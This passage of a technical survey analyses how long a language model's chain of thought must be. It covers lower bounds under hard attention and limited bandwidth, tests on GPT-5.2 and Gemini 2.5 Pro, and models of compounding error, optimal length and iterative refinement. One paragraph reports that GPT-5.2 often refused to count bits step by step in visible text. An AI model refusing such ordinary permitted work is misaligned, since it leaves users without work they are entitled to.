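Their proof for majority uses the pigeonhole principle. Suppose the summary has one bit, and take three prefixes that are identical except for three bits, which are 111, 011 or 001. One bit has only two values, so at least two of the prefixes have the same summary. If those are the prefixes with 111 and 011, adding the suffix 001 to both gives one input with four ones among these six bits and another with three. If the remaining bits are half ones and half zeros, only the input with four has a majority of ones.

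Attention could still reveal the difference by selecting one of the three bits. To prevent this, the proof places the remaining bits wherever the attention scores are highest, so that attention selects only bits that the prefixes have in common. Each new token in the chain can direct attention elsewhere, so the proof must place more bits this way for every token. As long as the input has room for them, the model receives the same information from both inputs, so it writes the same chain and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

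The decoys run out at a chain length of about n/(4ᵃ⁺¹b). The proof therefore gives a minimum of about one chain token for every 16 bits of input with a one-bit summary and one selected token, but only one for every 2.1 million bits with an 8-bit summary and 8 selected tokens. As with hard attention, the result shows how the minimum chain length grows with the input but doesn't give a usable number of tokens.

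### Matching the bounds from above

In the original model, a chain of n + 1 tokens is enough to answer any yes-or-no question, including questions that no computer can answer. The chain can copy out the whole input, so wherever the cut falls, either the prefix or the suffix contains a complete copy. Since computing power on both sides is unlimited, that side can solve the problem outright. Because of this loophole, the model can never give a yes-or-no question a lower bound above n + 1.

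Tomlinson and colleagues close the loophole by requiring that the model compute the summary itself under the same bandwidth limits. Their lower bounds hold with or without this restriction, and the upper bounds below hold with it:

| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n bits | Ω(n) | O(n log n) |
| Triplet matching in a list of n numbers | Ω(n) | O(n) |
| Path in a directed graph with n points and m edges | Ω(m) | O(n²) |

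For majority, the chain includes the count after every bit, and each count takes about log₂ n binary digits. A real language model can write a moderately large count as one token, so the extra factor of log₂ n may not appear in practice.

Triplet matching is the task of deciding whether the last number in a list and two of the others add up to a multiple of a given number. For each entry, the model writes the number that would complete the triplet in its chain of thought and uses attention to check whether the list contains it.

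The chain for finding a path visits one point at a time and rewrites the status of all n points after each visit. In a dense graph, where the number of edges grows as n², the two bounds match. In a sparse graph they differ, and nobody knows whether a shorter chain exists.

Simulating a Turing machine takes more tokens here than in the hard-attention model. Simulating t steps there takes only O(t) tokens, because a token from an unlimited vocabulary can include the position on the tape. With the limited vocabulary, the model has to write out the whole tape after every step. For majority this takes about n² tokens, which is why Tomlinson and colleagues designed a chain for each problem directly.

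### Pointer chasing

A chain does not always have to grow with the input, even when the problem is BAPO-hard. In pointer chasing, the input is a list of n numbers, each giving a position in the list, and the task is to start at position 1 and follow κ pointers. In the list 4, 1, 5, 3, 2, position 1 leads to 4, position 4 leads to 3 and position 3 leads to 5. For κ = 3, the answer is 5 and the chain is 4, 3, 5.

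To produce each token, the model needs to attend only to the position given by the previous token. Following ten pointers takes ten tokens whether the list has a hundred entries or a million, provided that a single token can represent any position. Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that a model with a constant number of layers and constant bandwidth cannot follow a growing number of pointers without a chain. If the number of pointers, κ, grows like log n or √n, the problem therefore needs a chain, but the chain can be much shorter than the input. A model with several layers might follow more than one pointer per token, so κ is only an upper bound on the number of tokens needed.

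κ is the natural measure of problem size here. A longer list with the same κ takes more compute to read but does not require a longer chain. The number of tokens the problem appears to need could therefore grow in a test that increased κ, but would stay constant in one that increased only the length of the list.

### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer generations, on majority, triplet matching and path finding. They used problem sizes of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101. At each size, they gave each model 500 instances of each problem, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. The graphs had at most three times as many edges as points, so the input grew linearly with the number of points.

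The team made the majority problems as hard as possible by using strings in which the numbers of ones and zeros differed by one. In the matching problems without a solution, no number had its partner in the list, so a model had to check the whole list. The graph problems were easier because random extra edges often created short routes to the target.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing as problems grew. At low, medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on all three problems, and its number of reasoning tokens grew approximately linearly with problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also fell to the level of guessing at its smallest token budget, 128. With reasoning, it did much better but used far more tokens than GPT-5.2, between 8,000 and 9,000 at size 101 on majority and triplet matching. Its accuracy on majority still declined to about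 0.75 at the larger sizes.

GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens on three BAPO-easy problems. When it looked for the largest number in a list or compared two bit strings, its token use levelled off while accuracy stayed nearly perfect. On the third problem, finding the rightmost even number, token use increased with problem size. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the model was making up for poor information about positions, whereas their theory assumes this information is perfect.

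These measurements again concern native length, and six sizes up to 101 are too few to distinguish growth like n from growth like n log n. The team also tried to control the length by turning off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asking it to reason in its visible answer. They told it either to think step by step, to follow a given algorithm, or to use exactly 50, 100 or 200 words.

On triplet matching and path finding, accuracy was high under the instructions without a word limit, and token use grew roughly linearly with problem size. Limits of 50 and 100 words improved accuracy only partly, and accuracy declined as problems grew. With a 200-word limit, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at size 101 and used far less text than when it reasoned internally. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that 50 and 100 words are below the minimum length for these problems, but the evidence supports only the narrower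 conclusion that these limits were too short for GPT-5.2 with this prompt. Another model, or the same model after training on short chains, might do better.

On the majority problem, GPT-5.2 fell far short of what an existing method can achieve. When asked to count the ones step by step in visible text, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's measures to keep the model from revealing its internal reasoning caused the refusals. The poor results on majority with a visible chain therefore do not measure how long a chain the problem needs.

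### Which limits apply to real transformers

Parity needs a chain that grows linearly with input length under hard attention, but no chain in the BAPO model. In circuit theory, the answer depends on numerical precision. He and colleagues show that with fixed precision, a single pass can do almost no better than guessing on long random strings. This limit disappears if precision grows like log n. A lower bound therefore depends on both the problem and the model of the transformer, and it applies to a real transformer only if the model allows everything the real one can do.

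Both models are simplified. Hard attention cannot average over many positions, as ordinary attention can. The BAPO model limits communication but not depth, so it makes some problems look far easier than they are. For example, if TC0 ≠ NC1, shallow circuits can do no better than chance at computing the product of a long sequence of elements of A5. The BAPO model needs no chain for this problem, because the product of the prefix has only 60 possible values and fits in six bits.

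The BAPO model may be too strict, because its bounds assume that bandwidth stays constant as the input grows, which the design of a transformer doesn't guarantee. Schnabel and colleagues base the assumption on tests in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini failed on fairly small BAPO-hard problems and did well on BAPO-easy ones. These results support the assumption for the models tested but don't prove it for transformers in general.

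Amiri and colleagues defend hard attention by distinguishing what a transformer can represent from what it can learn. Ordinary attention can represent parity without a chain, but training rarely finds that solution on long strings. One explanation is sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so its sensitivity is the input length n, the largest possible value. Hahn and Rofin had shown that transformers can represent such functions only with parameter settings where a small change causes a large error. This is a reason to expect parity to be hard to learn without a chain, but most of He and colleagues' small models did learn it that way after suitable training. It is still unknown whether transformers with ordinary attention can learn to solve these problems with chains that grow more slowly than the input.

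The results for majority and path finding depend less on the choice of theoretical model, because both problems need a chain of linear length under both hard attention and limited bandwidth. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on parity is harder to interpret, because its chains grew linearly, as the hard-attention bound requires, but would also have done so if the model tended to count bit by bit even when it didn't need to.

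### Worst cases and average accuracy

Like most of the circuit results, these lower bounds apply to getting every input right, so they imply little about the chain length needed for 95% accuracy. Suppose that, in the hard-attention proof, fixing 10 bits of a 1,000-bit string is enough to determine the model's answer. Only one string in 1,024 has those 10 values, and the model gets the parity wrong on half of these strings. The proof therefore guarantees an error rate of only about 0.05%, though the true rate may be much higher.

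A model can reach high average accuracy on majority without any chain. On random bits, an 8-bit summary of the prefix can record which of 256 roughly equally likely ranges contains the prefix's surplus of ones. The suffix's surplus is available exactly, so the answer is in doubt only if the prefix surplus that would cancel it falls in the recorded range. This happens for about one string in 256. A single step with a constant bandwidth of 8 bits can therefore be right more than 99% of the time on random strings of any length. It fails on nearly balanced strings, like those in the GPT-5.2 test.

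The minimum length can thus depend heavily on the error level ε and on which inputs occur. He and colleagues proved average-case limits for a constant number of passes, but Amiri and colleagues left average-case bounds on chain length to future research.

### Fixed token budgets

If a problem needs at least cn tokens in the worst case for inputs of length n, a model limited to B tokens must fail on some input once n exceeds B/c, however it was trained. Tomlinson and colleagues draw this conclusion for methods that compress reasoning. Developers of these methods usually report the percentage reduction in tokens on a benchmark whose problems have no common measure of size. On a problem that needs a linear chain, using 30% fewer tokens lets a model handle inputs about 1.4 times as long within the same limit, but the required chain length still grows linearly with input length.

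The constants in the proofs are too small to show where a given budget begins to fail, so that has to be measured. If 200 words were only just enough for GPT-5.2 at size 101, and the requirement stayed proportional to size, 2,000 words would be enough up to about size 1,000. The team relates its results to a hypothesis by Lee, Che and Peng that every problem has a minimum chain length, and recommends testing compression on problems of several sizes and on problems whose minimum chain length grows at different rates. On pointer chasing with a constant number of pointers, a compressed chain could keep working however long the list became.

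## Mathematical models of a task split into steps that can fail

A chain that meets these minimum lengths can still fail, because the model may make a mistake at any step. Several theories estimate how this risk depends on length. In all of them, a step is one intermediate result, which may take one or more tokens.

### Compounding error

Suppose a chain has N steps, each step fails with probability p independently of the others, and the answer is correct only if every step is. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the resulting accuracy and a simple upper bound:

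accuracy = (1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN),

where e is about 2.718. If p is 1%, accuracy is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. It drops below one half at step 69.

A target accuracy therefore limits the error rate per step. For a chain of N steps to reach 99% accuracy, the probability p that a step fails can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/N). For 100 steps, that is about one failure in 10,000 steps. A chain of 10,000 steps is a hundred times as long and allows about a hundredth of that error rate, or one failure in a million steps.

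*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun the argument that compounding error dooms language models on long texts, and rejects it because errors are not spread evenly over the tokens. Most tokens carry little risk, while a few key tokens decide whether the text stays on course. If k of n tokens are key, accuracy is about

(1 − p_key)^k × (1 − p_other)^(n−k).

In a chain of 1,000 tokens with 50 key ones, an error rate of 1% on the key tokens and 0.001% on the rest gives an accuracy of 60%. An error rate of 1% on every token would give an accuracy of 0.004%. If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the chain's length, accuracy still decays exponentially, but more slowly.

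### Detecting and repairing errors

The assumption that matters most is that no error is ever repaired. Suppose instead that a model whose work has gone wrong puts it right at the next step with probability r. If a is the probability that the work is correct after one step, the probability after the next is

(1 − p)a + r(1 − a).

Over many steps, accuracy settles at r/(r + p). With p = 1% and r = 20%, it stays above 95% however many steps there are. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same recurrence for a model that repeatedly revises a whole answer, seeing only the previous version each time.

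With repair, the highest error rate that still meets a target accuracy depends on r but no longer on N. To maintain 99% accuracy with p = 1%, a model would have to repair 99% of its errors at the next step. With p = 0.1%, repairing 10% is enough.

Some errors cannot be repaired, such as a payment that an AI agent has already sent. If p is 1% and one error in a hundred is permanent, the chance of avoiding a permanent error halves about every 6,900 steps. This is again exponential decay, but at a hundredth of the rate when no errors can be repaired.

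Checking also takes computation. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) adapts John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, and inserts a restoring stage after every few steps. A check as long as five steps, run after every ten, makes a chain of any length 50% longer. According to the paper, reliability then stays bounded for chains of any length, provided the restoring stage errs less often than the steps it corrects. Later checks must also catch the errors that earlier ones missed, or those errors accumulate. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed more than a million steps by voting at every step.

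Models can also learn to correct their own errors. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) randomly corrupted a transformer's internal state during training, so that the model had to detect and correct wrong values before continuing.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out successful repairs and can't be used to estimate r.

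### When smaller steps are easier

If p is the same however finely a task is divided, extra steps without repair can only do harm. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, let the error per step shrink as the steps get smaller. Their task is a sum with T additions, which the model solves in N equal steps. M stands for the model's capability, the number of additions it can handle in one step. Each step contains T/N additions, and the model gets its result wrong with probability T/(NM). It may also pick the wrong sub-problem to work on, with probability σ, which acts as noise at every step. Apart from a constant factor, accuracy is

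A(N) = [(1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM))]^N.

For T/M = 0.5, this gives:

| Steps | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.551 |
| 4 | 0.586 | 0.563 |
| 8 | 0.597 | 0.551 |
| 20 | 0.603 | 0.493 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.222 |

To find the peak, write y for T/(NM), take the logarithm of A(N) and set its derivative to zero:

ln(1 − σ) + ln(1 − y) + y/(1 − y) = 0.

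When y is small, the last two terms add up to about y²/2, and ln(1 − σ) is about −σ. So y is about √(2σ), and the optimal length is

N* ≈ T/(M√(2σ)).

The approximation gives 3.5 steps for the example, and the exact solution is 3.9.

Without noise, accuracy rises with each added step toward a limit of e^(−T/M), which is 0.607 here. It can't go higher because N steps with an error rate of T/(NM) produce T/M errors on average, however large N is. A target of 99% requires T/M to be about 0.01 or less, and a model that strong would reach 99% in a single step, so under this formula a chain is almost useless for demanding targets.

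That conclusion depends on the error being proportional to step size. If it were proportional to the square of step size, as in (T/(NM))², the average number of errors would shrink as N grew, and without noise a long enough chain could reach any target below 100%. With the same 1% noise, accuracy would peak at about 90% with five steps instead of 56% with four.

Wu and colleagues extend their result to any error rate that falls with N and levels off. They prove that accuracy tends to zero as chains grow very long, and that any optimal length greater than one step is above a lower bound that rises with T and falls with M. But with 1% noise, each step still fails about 86% of the time at that bound, so the bound hardly constrains where the optimum lies or how it changes with T and M.

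How N* grows with the size of the problem depends on the noise. If σ is fixed, N* is proportional to T. Wu and colleagues instead set σ = T/C, where C is the greatest difficulty that training prepared the model for. N* is then about √(CT/2)/M, so quadrupling T only about doubles both the optimal length and the number of additions in each step. If T quadruples in the example, so that T/M is 2 and σ is 4%, the optimal length rises from 3.9 to 8.4 steps and peak accuracy falls from 56% to 7%.

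### Tests on sums, mathematics and code

Wu and colleagues trained small transformers with 5 to 9 layers to add single digits, keeping only the last digit of each result. A control token set how many additions the model did in each step, from 1 to 12, so the researchers could vary the chain length without changing the problem. Accuracy rose and then fell as chains got longer. It peaked at longer chains for larger sums and at shorter chains for models with more layers, as the theory predicts.

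For sums with 24 additions, one of these models reached 96% accuracy with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. These figures support a peak but not the linear formula. Under that formula, 96% accuracy requires e^(−24/M) to be at least 0.96, so M would have to be at least about 590 additions per step. No step in the training data had more than 12, so M is better understood as a fitted constant.

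The formula also implies that smaller steps fail less often, but if no errors were repaired, the failure rate per step rose from 0.8% with 5 steps to 1.6% with 24. Noise that varies with step size could explain this. During training, the loss for choosing the next sub-problem was about three times as high with one addition per step as with twelve. Wu and colleagues treated the noise as constant because the loss for the step results varied far more, by a factor of ten thousand.

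They then trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. The model started with an even mixture of lengths and increasingly chose 5 steps, the most accurate length. They explain this by treating the choice of length as a choice among slot machines with different odds, in which the training they analyse eventually makes the model always pick the best one. In a test on programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's chains became shorter on average as its accuracy improved. Their theory predicts that a model that begins below its optimal length should instead write more, which may be what happened with DeepSeek-R1.

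The team also sampled 60 solutions to each of a set of hard competition problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using worked examples to encourage different lengths. The best length, counted in lines of text, fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Harder problems had longer optimal chains, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.57 for five models. For the largest model, the longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than those of the best length. Picking the best of several noisy averages probably exaggerates this gap. The solutions also differed in more than length, since a model may write more because its solution is already going wrong.

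Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing the task rather than as separate activities, so in their formula a later step can never correct an error in an earlier one.

### Choosing among many possible answers

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive an optimal length without assuming how error depends on the difficulty of a step. They treat a question as a choice among S possible answers. If D training examples are spread evenly over the answers, each answer has D/S of them. A new question is then farther from the nearest example with the same answer, by a factor of S^(1/d), where d is the number of independent dimensions along which questions vary. More answers also crowd the same space, so the model's output has to change more sharply between them, by another factor of S^(1/d). Together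 this gives

error ≈ c × S^(2/d) × D^(−1/d),

where c is a constant.

A chain replaces the one large choice with k smaller ones. If each has m options, they can distinguish m^k = S answers. The errors of the steps add up to at most k × m^(2/d), times the same constants. Since k = ln S / ln m, the total is smallest when m^(2/d)/ln m is smallest. That happens at

m = e^(d/2) and k = (2/d) ln S.

For d = 3 and a million possible answers, the best number of options is 4.5 and the best number of steps is 9.2. Leaving out the constants, the errors compare as follows:

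| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 65 |
| 6 | 10 | 28 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 25 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 110 |

In the last row, many different chains lead to the same answer, so the effective number of options per step is close to one. Going from one step to nine cuts the error 400-fold, but any length between 6 and 20 steps does nearly as well as the best length. The optimum depends heavily on d. With d = 20 it would be 1.4 steps, so a chain would hardly be worthwhile.

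The rise after the optimum comes from the formula's implicit assumption that a step with only one option has a relative error of 1, when it should have none. This minimum error per step has the same effect as the noise in Wu and colleagues' formula.

### When the number of answers grows with the problem

The optimal length depends on the logarithm of S, but it can still grow linearly with problem size because S can grow exponentially. An answer with n decimal digits has 10^n possibilities, so ln S is about 2.3n. With d = 3, the optimal length is then about 1.5n steps. The optimal length also grows linearly with n for a plan of n moves with a fixed number of options at each move. If the answer is a position in a list of n items, ln S is only ln n, and for a yes-or-no question it is constant.

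Parity is a yes-or-no question, so the formula gives the same length for ten bits as for ten thousand, though hard-attention transformers provably need a chain that grows linearly with the number of bits. The theory does not apply to parity because it assumes that questions with the same answer lie close together, and flipping any single bit changes the parity.

An experiment with images shows how much depends on this assumption. Nadgir and colleagues trained a model to sort photographs from 100 categories into larger groups. Error rose as a power of the number of groups when similar categories were grouped together, but stayed roughly constant when the groups were random.

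### Tests of the optimal depth

The team also trained two-layer transformers on a logic task in which a value passes down a branching tree and may flip at each branch. For a fixed number of answers, errors were lowest when every level of the tree had the same number of branches. They then made the trees deeper than necessary, so that several paths led to each answer. The extra depth hurt performance when there were few branches and helped when there were many, up to an intermediate depth. These results match the theory well, but the task was built to have the structure that the theory assumes.

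For larger models they used five instructions, ranging from "Only show important steps" to a request to check every step twice. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH-500. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and sorted the problems into four groups by how much the model wrote. The problems with the longest chains, which they regard as the hardest, had no clear optimal length, although more text sometimes lowered accuracy there too.

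Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that an optimal length exists. They chose the boundaries between the AIME groups to get the clearest signal, which makes the pattern in the other three less convincing. The instructions also changed what the model did. Asking it to check each step twice adds repetition and a chance to correct errors, whereas the theory is about dividing a choice into smaller ones.

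### Errors that become more likely along the chain

All the formulas so far give a step the same risk wherever it comes in the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the risk at step i is p₀ + g × i, which rises by g with each step. The probability of N steps without an error is then at most

exp(−p₀N − gN(N + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o (2024), they estimate p₀ at 0.02 and g at 0.001. The bound falls to 50% after about 22 steps, whereas it would take 35 steps if the risk stayed constant at 2%. For a 95% target, the limit is about 2.4 steps.

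They fitted these numbers to results from a puzzle in which the model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Problem size is the minimum number of swaps needed. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30 and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across twelve models, accuracy dropped to 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. Part of the decline may come from the number of items, because eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so puzzles that need more must have 12 or 16 items.

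Other work also finds that errors accelerate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed almost perfect for short sequences, then fell faster than exponentially around a certain length. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) assumes, for convenience, that each step's chance of being correct shrinks exponentially with its position. Under this assumption, the tenth step would be correct at most about once in 8,000 tries, which is far too pessimistic for models that write thousands of steps.

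Guo and colleagues attribute the increase in errors to attention, which spreads over more tokens as the text grows. They estimate that the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase, and they did not measure the mechanism that would have to explain the rest. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so they infer that the architecture, rather than training, sets the limit.

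One small model and one training set are weak evidence for that. In work by He and colleagues, small transformers followed 128 moves without error by writing out every product, so this architecture can track a state exactly for more than a hundred steps. The range of 19 to 31 applies to twelve models that newer generations have replaced.

### Handing steps to a tool

Guo and colleagues conclude that models should leave long exact computations to a program. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved 17 to 42% by reasoning alone and 76 to 94% with a solver. Encouraging longer reasoning added about one percentage point, and revealing the right number of swaps added 4 to 7 points. The models still failed with the solver when they made mistakes passing it the problem or copying its result.

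When a model uses a tool, errors don't compound across state updates because the program performs each one exactly. The model can still fail when it writes the request or reads the reply. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell only from 94% to 82% across the range of sizes.

The solver in this test was always right and solved the whole puzzle, so the gain is an upper limit. For many problems, no such program exists or the hard part is working out what to compute. The 50% point marks where unaided reasoning becomes unreliable, but a tool can help at smaller sizes too, since it was better at every size that Guo and colleagues tested.

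### A correct chain and a mistaken one

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, separate the good that a chain does from the harm. They describe it as a series of questions, each of which depends on the earlier questions and answers. To multiply 7 by 26, a model may ask for 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and finally 140 + 42 = 182. The average error of the final answer is at most the sum of two risks:

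- The oracle-trajectory risk is the error on the last question when all earlier answers are correct. In the example, it is the risk of adding 140 and 42 wrongly. The chain is useful because this question is easier than the original one and more like those in the training data.
- The trajectory-mismatch risk is the error that comes from arriving at a different last question. A model that takes 7 × 2 to be 16 ends up adding 160 and 42, and even a perfect addition gives the wrong product.

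How fast the mismatch grows depends on two factors. One is how strongly a change in a question alters the model's answer, and the other is how strongly a change in the earlier text alters the next question. If ρ is their product, the bound for K steps is usually proportional to

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(K−2).

For 101 steps, this sum is 2 if ρ is 0.5, 100 if ρ is 1, and about 138,000 if ρ is 1.1. Small errors die out when ρ is below 1, as in methods that repeatedly refine an estimate. But even when ρ is below 1, the mismatch can grow exponentially if each question amplifies changes in the question before it.

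Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model that is almost right on every question can still reach the largest possible error if its answers, the rule that produces the questions or the measure of error can change discontinuously. This limits the use of their bound for exact tasks, where a wrong digit is not a small error that could shrink to nothing. The theory also assumes a fixed number of steps and a deterministic model, and it does not give an optimal length.

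### Larger problems and stronger models

| Theory | Larger problem | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error, no repair | Accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps | Can take more steps, in inverse proportion to its error rate |
| Constant error with repair | Accuracy settles at a level that does not depend on length | Settles at a higher level |
| Wu and colleagues | Optimal length grows like T or √T, and peak accuracy falls | Optimal length falls like 1/M, and peak accuracy rises |
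| Nadgir and colleagues | Optimal length grows like ln S | Optimal length falls, because the model captures more of the d dimensions |
| Guo and colleagues | Accuracy falls faster than exponentially | Reaches 50% at a greater depth, 28 swaps for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 20 for one with 8 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Error stays bounded or grows linearly or exponentially | Smaller errors on single questions lower the bound |

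Some theories give stronger models shorter chains and others give them longer ones because the entries describe two different quantities. The optimal length for a fixed problem falls as models get stronger, because a stronger model can solve the problem in fewer, larger steps. The number of steps a model can take before accuracy drops below a target rises with reliability. With fixed noise, Wu and colleagues' optimum depends only on T/M, so a model that is twice as capable and works on problems twice as large should write chains of the same length. Comparing native lengths across generations of models therefore provides little evidence about this theory unless the problems stay the same.

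In Wu and colleagues' formula with fixed noise, the highest accuracy that any chain length can reach is about e^(−(T/M)(1 + √(2σ))). With 1% noise, no chain length reaches 95% accuracy once T/M exceeds about 0.045. Exceeding this limit requires steps that fail less often, a way to repair errors, or a tool that does some steps exactly.

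## Mathematical models in which each step refines an estimate

Many numerical methods produce a complete answer at every step and keep improving it, whereas a model that divides a task into parts has no complete answer until the last step. To find the square root of 2, for example, one can start with 1.5 and repeatedly average the current guess with 2 divided by that guess, which gives 1.4167 and then 1.4142. If each step shrinks the error by a known factor, one can calculate how many steps are needed to reach a target. The error ε in such models is a squared distance from the right answer, not the share of wrong answers.

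### A chain that estimates weights

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a chain in which each step refines an estimate. The prompt contains L examples, each with D input numbers and one output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. The task is to find the D weights. The examples could be shopping receipts that list the quantity of each product and the total paid. The weights would then be the prices.

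Each step of the chain is a complete list of estimated weights, starting from zeros. To get the next list, the model works out the outputs that the current weights imply, compares them with the outputs in the prompt, and corrects the weights according to the differences:

ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ − (1/α) A X(Xᵀŵₜ − y).

Here ŵₜ is the estimate after t steps, X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs, and α = L/D is the number of examples per weight. The matrix A turns the differences into corrections. The model learns A during training from M other tasks of the same kind, or τ = M/D tasks per weight, and then uses the same A at every step.

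If A only scales the corrections, the update is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate in the direction that reduces its error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual normalization of the attention weights, can carry out one step of gradient descent, and that layers trained on regression tasks learned to do so. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one such layer cannot do better than this single step. A chain of thought lets the model apply the layer repeatedly.

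Takanami and Pehlevan assume that the examples in the test prompt contain no noise. Every step then multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix. Let Eₜ be the average squared error per weight, which starts at 1. If D, L and M grow together in fixed proportions, the error of a long chain follows

Eₜ − E_∞ ≈ K t^(−1/2) Λᵗ,

where E_∞ is the error floor, Λ is the factor by which each further step changes the error, and K is a constant. All three depend only on α, τ and the amount of noise in the training tasks, σ².

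### Four regimes and what they cost

What happens in a long chain depends on whether there is at least one example per weight and whether τ exceeds a threshold, τ_c:

| Regime | Examples per weight | Training tasks per weight | Steps needed for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | More than 1 | Above τ_c | About ln(K/ε) / ln(1/Λ) |
| Polynomial decay | More than 1 | Exactly τ_c | About (K/ε)² |
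| Saturation | Fewer than 1 | Above τ_c | About ln(K/(ε − E_∞)) / ln(1/Λ), for targets above the floor |
| Overthinking | Any number | Below τ_c | Targets below the error at the optimal length are out of reach |

When the error decays exponentially, each tenfold reduction takes the same number of extra steps. At the threshold, Λ is 1 and only the factor t^(−1/2) remains, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many steps. When the error saturates at a floor, the number of steps grows without limit as the target approaches that floor.

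Overthinking occurs because corrections can overshoot. A correction that removes 130% of an error leaves 30% of it in the opposite direction, and a correction of more than 200% leaves a larger error than before. When the model has trained on too few tasks, its matrix A has flaws, and repeating the update amplifies the errors those flaws cause.

The first steps can still reduce the total error. Suppose that 99% of the squared error shrinks by a factor of ten at each step while the other 1% grows by 20%. The total squared error falls from 1 to 0.018 after three steps, then rises, and after 26 steps it is larger than at the start.

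Just below the threshold, the optimal chain length is proportional to 1/(τ_c − τ), and the error at that length is proportional to one over the square root of the length. Halving the lowest achievable error therefore requires enough additional training tasks to close three quarters of the gap to the threshold, which makes the optimal chain four times as long.

The proof is complete only for unlimited training tasks. For the general law, Takanami and Pehlevan use standard approximations from random matrix theory and an unproved assumption. In their simulations, errors approached the predicted curves as D grew, although long chains did somewhat worse than predicted when D was small.

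### Forty examples per weight

With unlimited training tasks and no noise, the law for more than one example per weight becomes

Eₜ ∝ t^(−3/2) (2√α/(α + 1))^(2t).

For α = 40, the number in brackets is 0.31. Its square is 0.095, so each step eventually cuts the error about tenfold. The exact formula behind the law gives these errors:

| Steps | Squared error per weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.024 |
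| 2 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 0.000070 |
| 4 | 0.0000047 |
| 5 | 0.00000034 |

Each early step cuts the error by more than a factor of ten because much of the error lies in directions where it shrinks faster. Reaching an error of one in a million takes five steps, and reaching one in a trillion takes about twice as many.

With 4 examples per weight, each step eventually cuts the error by a factor of 1.6, and reaching an error of one in a million takes 21 steps. Each step uses every example, so the longer chain makes 84 example uses per weight, compared with 200 for the shorter chain. But it takes about four times as many sequential steps, so it may be slower even though it needs fewer operations.

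Noise in the test prompt puts a floor of σ²/(α − 1) on the error but doesn't change the threshold. If noise adds 1% to the variance of the outputs, the floor with 40 examples per weight is about 0.00026. The chain reaches this floor in about four steps, and further steps don't improve the estimate.

### What training and the prompt contribute

The number of training tasks determines whether repeating the update is safe, and the number of examples determines how fast the error shrinks and whether it can reach zero. With too few examples, repeating the update can't remove all the error, just as rereading a $3 receipt for one apple and one pear can't reveal the price of either, because any two prices that add up to $3 fit the receipt.

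In the same way, fewer than D examples leave some combinations of the weights undetermined. With unlimited training tasks, the floor is 1 − α, so a prompt with half as many examples as weights leaves half of the original squared error. The floor is higher with fewer training tasks, and only more examples in the prompt can remove it.

The two quantities also interact, because the threshold τ_c depends on α. Without noise, the formula for it simplifies to

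τ_c = 1 + (α + 3)/(α(α − 1)) for α > 1, and τ_c = 1 + (3α + 1)/(1 − α) for α < 1.

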